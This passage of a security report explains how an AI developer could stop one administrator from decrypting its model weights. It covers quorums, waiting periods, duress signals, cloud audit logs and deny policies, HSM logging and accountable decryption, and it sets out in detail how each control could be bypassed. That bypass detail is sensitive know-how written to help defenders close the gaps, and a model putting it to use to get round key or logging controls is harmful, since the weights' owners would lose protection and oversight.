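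The rule applied to physical rooms, and the report's criticism of "key management" appears to refer to the keys to the racks. A cloud quorum would not have the same defects, but an approved login lets A edit a policy that B never sees, much as an unlocked rack lets one of the two people act while the other looks away.

### Whether more people make a system safer

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, partly because any new guard might be a traitor. With the same 2% chance for each person, going from one guard to five raises the chance of having at least one traitor from 2% to 9.6%. Sagan also argued that people in a group leave difficult work to each other, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

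The evidence in Bunn and Sagan's guide supports the first two reasons fairly well. After Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi received death threats in 1984, officials added security at her residence. Two of her guards, one newly added and the other a longtime favorite, then conspired and killed her. Guards also committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database covering guarded non-nuclear sites.

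In one case of people leaving work to each other, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was monitoring an army officer's messages to a known extremist. Neither was, and in 2009 the officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. At a Russian nuclear institute, the hallway to a vault had two radiation monitors, one after the other. Staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because a neighboring building triggered it, and every insider knew this.

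A quorum member, however, has less power than an armed guard, because a dishonest member needs accomplices, while a guard can shoot the person they are protecting without help. Requiring more people to agree therefore makes theft harder, as long as they decide independently. Bunn and Sagan themselves recommend several layers of protection and systems that can withstand a small group of insiders.

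Each argument is right about a different change. If Northmoor kept M at three but expanded its quorum from five members to ten, perhaps to have someone available at all hours, the chance of losing three independently would rise from 0.00008 to 0.0009, which is Sagan's effect. Requiring four approvals from seven members would lower the chance of independently losing the required number to about 0.000005. The quorum would also be easier to assemble than 3 of 5, though a cause shared by all seven would be just as dangerous.

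Sagan's point about shirking applies to either version. If B and C each assume the other has read the change, one person decides, despite the quorum of three out of five members. Northmoor could test for this by occasionally submitting a harmless but clearly improper request and counting how many people approve it.

### Waiting periods

Insurance Journal reported that one founder of a cryptocurrency protocol has split his holdings among vaults at four institutions. Each requires him to sign in person and then wait seven days before a withdrawal, and withdrawing all of the money takes a month. A kidnapper would have to control him throughout that month, including when he appeared in person to sign.

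A wait works best against hostage-taking. The Northern Bank gang held its hostages for about a day, and had the second official's family contact people who might miss them on the Monday. Holding hostages and hiding their absence for a week would be much harder. A wait also gives the owner of a stolen credential time to see a notice of the change, and gives colleagues of a willing insider time to ask questions.

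Delaying changes before they take effect does less against blackmail, because a person with a secret to protect may stay obedient for months. The delay is also useless if everyone who can cancel a change is under the same pressure. Northmoor should notify people outside the quorum of each pending change and let any one of them cancel it. A malicious cancellation would be a nuisance but would not release the weights.

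The emergency exception needs the most thought, because if three administrators can waive the wait, so can an adversary who controls three. Northmoor could require all five to approve a waiver and accept that it will sometimes have to wait even in an emergency. The wait should also apply to any attempt to shorten it.

### Members in different places

When three members make a quorum, spreading the members over several cities and countries makes it harder for one gang, office fire or government to reach three of them. No more than two should live, or have close family, under the same government, so a group of five needs at least three jurisdictions. Adding countries also adds governments that could put pressure on a member, but none of them would control enough members to make a quorum.

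The best-known example of dispersed holders is in the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A signing key at the system's root, or top level, lets computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia.

Each site has seven volunteers from around the world who do not work for ICANN. Each volunteer has the physical key to a deposit box that contains a smart card, and activating the HSM takes at least three of the seven cards. Another seven people hold shares of the secret for recovering a backup, and any five of them can recover it. ICANN staff control the rooms and safes, so the volunteers cannot use the key in the HSM without them.

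ICANN normally holds a public ceremony about four times a year. The volunteers attend in person, and the HSM signs material for the following months. ICANN streams the event and publishes the script in advance, so a volunteer who acted under threat would have to do so on camera, in front of people who know what the next step should be.

This arrangement disperses the people more than the hardware. Both sites are in the United States, so one government could seize every HSM, although it would still have to get past the HSMs' own protections. Living in different countries protected the volunteers against a local gang, but it also meant that a disruption to travel could keep many of them away at once. This happened in spring 2020, when the pandemic prevented many volunteers from traveling. Some sent their deposit box keys to ICANN's staff, who ran a reduced ceremony and signed nine months of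 material in advance.

Northmoor could copy the ceremony for rare operations such as restoring the HSM backup. Flying three people to a vault for an ordinary policy edit would be impractical, so everyday changes need remote approval. That again leaves the approvers dependent on the same laptop supplier and identity provider, and a compromise of either could affect several of them at once.

### Duress signals

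A duress signal lets someone report a threat while appearing to obey, such as by entering a second PIN that seems to work but alerts a security team. A panic button, a cruder version, ended a home robbery in Florida. Armed thieves were demanding a couple's remaining cryptocurrency when the husband pressed the button on their security system, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Users Face Home Invasions as Physical Attacks Double*.

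The Northern Bank gang asked about panic buttons at the start. A company should therefore assume that the adversary knows a duress signal exists, and make the normal and duress PINs behave identically on screen. But an adversary who already has the encrypted weights can find out within seconds whether the data key it received is real, so a duress PIN that merely withheld the key would expose the person who used it.

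Combining the signal with a waiting period largely solves this problem. If every new decryption right takes a day to become active, an administrator who enters the duress PIN sees the same message as anyone else, and the security team has a day to locate the family and call the police. When the team blocks the change, it can give a routine reason that does not implicate the administrator.

The duress signal doesn't protect against a willing insider or a stolen credential, and a person under a legal order might commit a crime by using it. It also works only if the security team believes it. When three protesters broke into a US nuclear weapons site in 2012, they set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking. Northmoor should rehearse its response to the signal, but not so often that the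 security team assumes a real one is a drill.

### Powers that nobody holds

If a key's rules permanently prevent any human identity from decrypting, nobody could force a decryption by threatening A, or even all five administrators at Northmoor, because none of them could decrypt or change the rules. An administrator under a legal order to decrypt could also truthfully answer that compliance is impossible.

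However, an adversary that doesn't know this may still kidnap an administrator and refuse to believe them when they explain it. The administrators are therefore safer if Northmoor publishes what they cannot do but keeps their names private. The drawback is that an honest administrator may need a power in an emergency that nobody holds.

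## Key policies and logs that no single administrator can change

A quorum leaves the power to decrypt with Northmoor's administrators but requires them to use it together. Northmoor could instead take that power away from all of them. Someone else would then usually hold it, so Northmoor needs to know who that is, what A can still do alone, and what the company gives up.

### Rules set above the administrator

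AWS lets a customer group accounts into an organization that one of them, the management account, controls. AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization* describes a trail that records events in every account. People in the other accounts, called member accounts, can see this trail but can't delete it, stop it or change which events it records. By default, only the management account can read the stored log.

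Suppose Northmoor kept its master key in a member account and gave A no access to the management account. A could still stop the member account's own trail, but the organization's trail would keep recording A's edit to the key policy and the decryption that followed. Northmoor would pay for a second copy of the key service's events.

Whoever runs the management account, or an account that it appoints to manage trails, can now turn off logging. The management account can also end the recording of a member account's events by removing that account from the organization. A member account's administrators can do the same if they have permission to leave the organization, so Northmoor should withhold that permission.

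The trail's setup can leave gaps. A trail that covers only one region would miss decryptions that use a replica of the master key in another region. If customers have to enable the trail's home region, member accounts that haven't enabled it send no logs to the trail. AWS also creates the trail in member accounts even when it can't deliver logs, for example because CloudTrail lacks permission to use the key that encrypts them. The security team should therefore check that entries arrive. It should also manage the log's encryption key itself, because if A managed that key, A might be able to interrupt delivery by changing the key's policy.

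Google Cloud customers can turn on Data Access logs for a whole organization, including projects created later. A project that Northmoor creates for its next model would therefore have these logs from the start. Google Cloud adds together the settings of the organization, folder and project, so a project owner can't turn off a log that the organization requires or cancel an exemption that the organization made.

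A project owner can still add exemptions, but Google's documentation is not entirely clear on whether they apply to a log that the organization turned on. Northmoor could find out by exempting a harmless test account and checking whether its requests still appear in the log. Until then, it should assume that a project owner can keep an identity's requests out of the log.

An organization can also deny decryption through a policy set above the individual account or project. At AWS, service control policies limit what users and roles in member accounts, including the root user, can do, and nobody in a member account can edit them. Northmoor could use one to deny decryption with the master key to everyone except the role that the inference service uses. Google's deny policies can do much the same when a company attaches them to a folder or the organization.

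A could still get access to the key in two ways. A could change who may use the inference service's role, so Northmoor must deny that as well. A could also edit the key policy to admit an account outside the organization, and service control policies don't restrict such accounts. To prevent this, Northmoor could use AWS resource control policies, which limit who can use the organization's keys wherever the request comes from, or it could deny all edits to the master key's policy.

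Service control policies don't restrict the management account's own users, and that account's administrator can remove any of these AWS rules. The smallest sufficient group may therefore still be one person, though no longer A. Because the management account needs little daily work, Northmoor can keep keys and weights out of it, lock away its login so that two people are needed to retrieve it, and raise an alarm at every use. These measures would be impractical for an account that five people use every day. The main drawback is that even urgent, legitimate changes must wait for those two people.

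### A key policy with no manager

A company can also write an AWS key policy that nobody in the company may change. AWS normally rejects a policy that would stop its author from editing it again, but customers can override that check. Northmoor's policy could let the inference service decrypt without allowing anyone to replace the policy or create grants. If it also left out the statement that gives the account access to the key, IAM policies could not grant access to the key either.

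AWS calls such a key unmanageable and treats it as an accident that the customer can fix by contacting AWS Support to regain access. Northmoor's staff therefore cannot change the policy on their own, as Northmoor intended, but Support could restore control of it. Whoever regained control could then add a decryption right. This is compatible with AWS's promise that nobody can export a master key, because Support would not reveal the key itself.

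The power therefore passes to AWS Support and to anyone who can convince it that they speak for Northmoor. AWS's guide to key policies doesn't describe what proof Support requires. A single administrator who controlled the account's registered email address and phone might look to Support like the owner. Northmoor should give control of both to people who don't manage keys, and ask AWS what proof it accepts and whom it notifies.

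Deny rules make this route harder. AWS notes that IAM policies can still deny access to a key whose policy gives the account no access, and an organization's deny rules also stay in force. If Support gave A control of the key policy, A still could not decrypt until someone lifted the organization's rule. The adversary would then need both Support's help and control of the management account. But if Support accepts the word of whoever runs the management account, one person might get both.

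### Keys released only to approved software

Azure can tie a key to particular software through confidential computing. The protected part of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the process by which the hardware proves what is running there is called attestation. Azure's version, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* and Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, works roughly as follows:

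1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it starts, called a measurement, and signs it.
2. An attestation service checks this evidence and issues a token that lists what it has confirmed, such as the type of TEE. The token includes a public key whose private half stays in the TEE.
3. The software sends the token to the key service. It also needs ordinary permission to have the key released.
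4. The key service compares the token with the key's release policy. If they match, it encrypts the master key with the software's public key and sends it.

An administrator can edit the release policy unless the customer marks it as immutable. After that, according to Microsoft's *Create Key*, nobody can remove the mark or change the policy "under any circumstances". Microsoft mentions no exception for its support desk, so this promise is stronger than anything AWS offers for a key policy.

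The immutable release policy also apparently doesn't govern decryption inside the HSM. Microsoft defines the policy as the conditions for exporting the key, and the key never leaves the HSM when it is used this way. Northmoor could leave decryption off the key's list of permitted operations, but Microsoft's *az keyvault key* includes that list among the settings that can be updated later. An administrator who could assign themselves the Crypto User role might therefore restore decryption and never need to satisfy the release policy. To close this route, Northmoor would have to put both role assignment and changes to the key under a quorum.

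The wording of the policy matters just as much, and it needs to require a particular measurement. Microsoft's sample policy accepts any confidential virtual machine that meets Azure's standards, whatever software it runs. If Northmoor made that policy immutable, A could still start such a machine, run a program of A's choice in it and give it permission to receive the key.

Every software update changes the measurement, so an immutable policy that names one version of the inference service would require Northmoor to create a new master key for each release. The policy could instead accept any version that carries the company's signature, but then whoever can sign software would control which versions can use the key. F, the engineer who can release software alone, would again need no one else's approval.

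Whoever runs the attestation service could also release the key by issuing a false token. Microsoft's two pages give conflicting accounts of which services a customer can use. According to one, only Microsoft's own is allowed, but according to the other, any service with suitable tokens may work. Northmoor should choose Microsoft's, because A could issue false tokens if A ran the service.

Releasing the master key also makes the audit log less complete. Once the software has the key, it can decrypt data keys without using the HSM, so the log records the release but none of the decryptions that follow.

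### Logging fixed at creation

Entrust's nShield HSMs belong to a Security World, and a company chooses whether to turn on audit logging when it creates one. Entrust says that nobody can add logging later, and that once on, it lasts as long as the Security World does. If logging is on, every HSM that joins must keep a log. The only way to stop logging on an HSM is to reinitialize it, which removes it from the Security World. A would then have an HSM that keeps no log but can't use the master key.

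The permanent log records decryptions only if the key's access rules include a flag for this. Entrust's *Audit* recommends recording every use of valuable keys that are rarely used, and Northmoor's 200 decryptions a day should be few enough to log. The person who creates the key sets the flag, so a second person should check it before the company encrypts anything. Someone who can extend the key's access rules might also be able to allow decryption without the flag, so the company should withhold the power to extend the rules when it creates the key.

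The HSM numbers its log entries and signs them in batches with a key that only it has, so an auditor can detect an altered entry or a missing number. A sudden loss of power can also leave a gap in the numbers. According to Entrust, the size of the gap is the maximum number of entries the HSM could have lost, and it may have lost none. An auditor can't tell whether a lost entry recorded a decryption, so Northmoor should investigate an unexplained power failure at the HSM as a possible theft.

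The people who run the computer that collects the log gain some control over it. According to Entrust's *nShield Audit Log Service*, the service copies entries to a database on that computer and removes them from the HSM. By default, it does not collect from an HSM until someone lists it, and if two computers collect from the same HSM, each gets only some of the entries. An administrator of the collecting computer could delete the database. The auditor could detect the deletion from the missing entry numbers but could not recover what the entries contained. Entrust advises companies to keep the auditor independent of the HSM's administrator, and Northmoor should also keep the auditor independent of whoever runs this computer.

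### Refusing to work without a log

Some nShield HSMs stop processing certain commands if uncollected log entries fill their storage, much as Thales' Luna does. The YubiHSM 2, a small USB HSM, holds only 62 log entries and normally overwrites the oldest, so 62 harmless commands are enough to erase the record of a decryption.

Yubico's *Logging and Logs* describes a "force audit" setting that stops the device from running commands it cannot record. When the log is full, the device refuses these commands until someone collects the entries. It still accepts logins, because collecting the entries requires one, and counts any logins it doesn't record. A customer can make the setting permanent, so that only a factory reset removes it. A reset also erases the keys, so it would not help someone steal them.

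A separate setting determines which commands the device records, and Northmoor would need to make that permanent too. Yubico's *Logging and Logs* says recording is on by default for all operations, but Yubico's *Set Command Audit Option* says it is off by default, so a buyer should check the device itself.

At 200 decryptions a day, 62 entries would last less than seven and a half hours, and logins use up entries as well. If the program that collects them failed in the evening, the inference service could be unable to load weights by morning. The person or program collecting the entries also needs to be monitored, since it can free the space and throw the entries away. Like the Luna, the YubiHSM links its entries in a chain, so an auditor who has the entries before and after a gap would notice it.

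HashiCorp's Vault, a program that companies use to store secrets and encrypt data, behaves similarly. If it has audit logs but can't write to any of them, it stops answering requests. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* says there is no workaround. A full disk, a crashed log collector or a firewall can block the logs, according to HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices*. Administrators can't fix the problem by adding another log, because Vault can't process that request while it is blocked.

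Vault refuses requests when it cannot write to any of its enabled audit logs. This protects against a log that breaks, but not against a dishonest administrator who has permission to disable logs. HashiCorp's */sys/audit* describes how an operator with high enough privileges can disable an audit log. Once every log is disabled, Vault answers requests normally.

It can also lock out an honest company. A security fix in 2025 made Vault reject log files that had a certain permission setting. HashiCorp's *Vault fails to unseal after upgrading to Vault 1.16.23* explains that customers with that setting could not unlock Vault after the upgrade. They could return to an earlier version, or use a recovery mode to delete the audit log's configuration. HashiCorp told them to contact support before trying the recovery mode, because the procedure also involves restoring the group of servers that run Vault.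 Because the recovery mode can be used to remove the log, a company should make sure that no administrator can use it alone.

### Accountable decryption

A log can still miss a decryption if one system decrypts and another decides what to record. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) proposed a device that decrypts only after it receives proof that the request is already in a log. With this device, Northmoor would encrypt its data key with a public key, and the matching private key would never leave the device.

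The log is a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one short value. Let Hash be a function that turns data into a fingerprint, such that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. For four requests, the tree's root is

h = Hash(Hash(R₁, R₂), Hash(R₃, R₄))

To prove that R₃ is in the log, its keeper supplies R₄ and Hash(R₁, R₂). Anyone who knows h can combine these with R₃ and check whether the result is h. The proof stays small as the log grows, taking about 20 values for a million requests. The keeper can also prove that a newer version of the log differs from an older one only by entries added at the end.

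A decryption takes these steps:

1. The requester asks the device for h, the last root it saw.
2. The requester enters the request R in the log, which now has the root h′.
3. The log's keeper supplies a proof that R is in the log with root h′, and a proof that this log extends the one with root h.
4. The requester sends R, h′ and both proofs to the device.
5. The device checks the proofs. If they are valid, it decrypts and stores h′ in place of h.

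The keeper could cheat by maintaining two logs, one for the device and one for Northmoor's security team. Each would pass every check, but A's request would appear only in the device's copy. To detect this, Ryan adds a second function to the device. The team sends the device an unpredictable value, such as a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the root it currently holds. The team can then check that root against its own copy of the log. If the team can't reach the device or the log, it should assume that someone is decrypting.

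Everyone has to trust the device and its maker, but not the log's keeper. Ryan suggests that an international group of companies could manufacture the device jointly. He leaves who may request a decryption to separate access controls, so A could still add a decryption right and use it, but could not keep the request out of the log.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) replaces the single device with several "trustees", which are simple programs or chips that each hold a share of the key. A trustee does its part of the decryption only after checking the same two proofs. With threshold cryptography, an adversary must corrupt enough trustees to reach the threshold. Reputable charities or foundations could run the trustees.

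Cheval and colleagues used the program ProVerif to prove the design's main property, which is that an honest person whose secret becomes known to anyone else will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can read and verify the log. The proof assumes that the trustees behave correctly and that only the owner had the secret in readable form to begin with. But Northmoor's data key is already in readable form on the inference service's machines, so a thief who took it from there would leave no decryption request in the log.

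Speed isn't a serious obstacle. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built a version that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) and lets users check whether someone has compromised the TEE. In *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, they report that decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 log entries.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI services. Its system is designed to protect users' conversations, but its handling of keys could suit weights too. A log service in one TEE holds the key to stored conversations. It releases the key only to inference software that has the expected measurement and that sends its entries to the same log. Before any user data leaves the protected environment, the software must record the exact contents, the recipient and a reason. In a test with AI agents that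 often called outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task.

Shiina and colleagues assume that the company running the service avoids misconduct users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust. A state intelligence service has no such reason to hold back. It needs one decryption, which would still count as unseen if Northmoor found the log entry a minute later. If the intelligence service already has the encrypted file, it may not care about being discovered afterward.

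Northmoor could close this gap by having the security team sign each new root after reading the latest requests. The device would accept a person's request only if a signed root covered it, while the inference service could continue without waiting for a signature. The signature would amount to a second approval, so people's requests would take longer.

Even without that, a complete log makes it much more useful to compare the number of log entries with the inference service's own count. If a cloud log exempted an administrator, this comparison would not reveal that administrator's requests. The complete log exempts nobody, so A's request would make the totals differ even if A used the service's identity.

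### Apple's destroyed administrator cards

Apple went further and destroyed the means of changing the HSMs that guard its backups of customers' saved passwords. A customer can recover a backup by entering a code. These codes are often short, so an insider who could try enough of them would eventually succeed. Apple's platform security guide says that the HSMs allow only ten attempts before destroying the record.

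The HSMs' software enforces that limit, so anyone who could replace the software could remove the limit. According to the guide, Apple has destroyed the administrator cards that permit changes to the software, and an attempt to alter it makes the HSMs delete their key. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Black Hat security conference in 2016 that his team had put the cards through a blender.

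If nobody copied a card first, nobody can now change the limit, not even Apple's staff under threat. Outsiders have to take Apple's word for this. A lone insider could still sabotage the HSMs by making them delete their key, but this would not reveal any passwords.

Apple also gave up the ability to repair a flaw in these HSMs' software. It can accept this because the HSMs protect a spare copy. If the HSMs delete their key, customers still have the passwords on their own devices and can create a new backup. Northmoor, by contrast, has no other copy of the weights file that its master key protects.

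### Locked out, or stuck with a mistake

The main objection to a fixed rule is that its owner can't correct it. Northmoor might lose its weights because a policy names a role that someone has deleted, or find that it has permanently approved the wrong software. The designs differ in what it takes to undo them:

| Restriction | Who can remove it | What removing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS organization trail or deny rule | The management account (for trails, also an account it appoints) | Nothing |
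| Google log required by the organization | Whoever sets the organization's IAM policy | Nothing |
| AWS key policy with no manager | AWS Support | Time |
| Vault's refusal to work without a log | An operator who can disable audit logs | Nothing |
| nShield logging | Whoever can reinitialize the HSM | That HSM's access to the keys |
| YubiHSM 2's permanent settings | Whoever can reset the device | The keys on the device |
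| Azure's immutable release policy | Nobody | Northmoor must replace the key |
| Apple's limit on attempts | Nobody | Apple must replace the HSMs |

If someone can remove a rule without losing anything, the rule is only as strong as that person, and a lockout is unlikely to last. The nShield and YubiHSM arrangements are more useful against A because one person can end the restriction, but doing so loses them the key and the adversary gets nothing.

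For an AI developer, a lockout is also easier to prepare for than a theft, which a spare copy of the weights can't remedy. Northmoor can keep a second encrypted copy under a separate master key and require a quorum of administrators for every decryption. If a fixed policy made the first copy unusable, three administrators could decrypt the second. The second copy gives attackers another way to reach the weights, so its quorum must be at least as strong as the protection on the first.

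A policy that approves too much is harder to deal with than one that approves too little, because a thief may be the first to notice it. Northmoor should try a policy in editable form for a few weeks before making it permanent. Two people should read the exact text immediately before and after that step, because the step would also make permanent any change that A had slipped in.

If Northmoor discovers the mistake later, it can create a new key with a better policy, encrypt the data key under it and delete the old key. Fixed policies are therefore much safer when the company can still replace and delete the keys they apply to. But when Azure's protection against hasty deletion is on, a deleted key stays recoverable for 7 to 90 days, depending on the customer's setting, and nobody can destroy it sooner. This guards against an administrator who deletes the master key out of spite, but it also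 means that anyone who can recover deleted keys can restore the old key with its faulty policy. Northmoor would have to put that permission under the quorum's control until the period ends.
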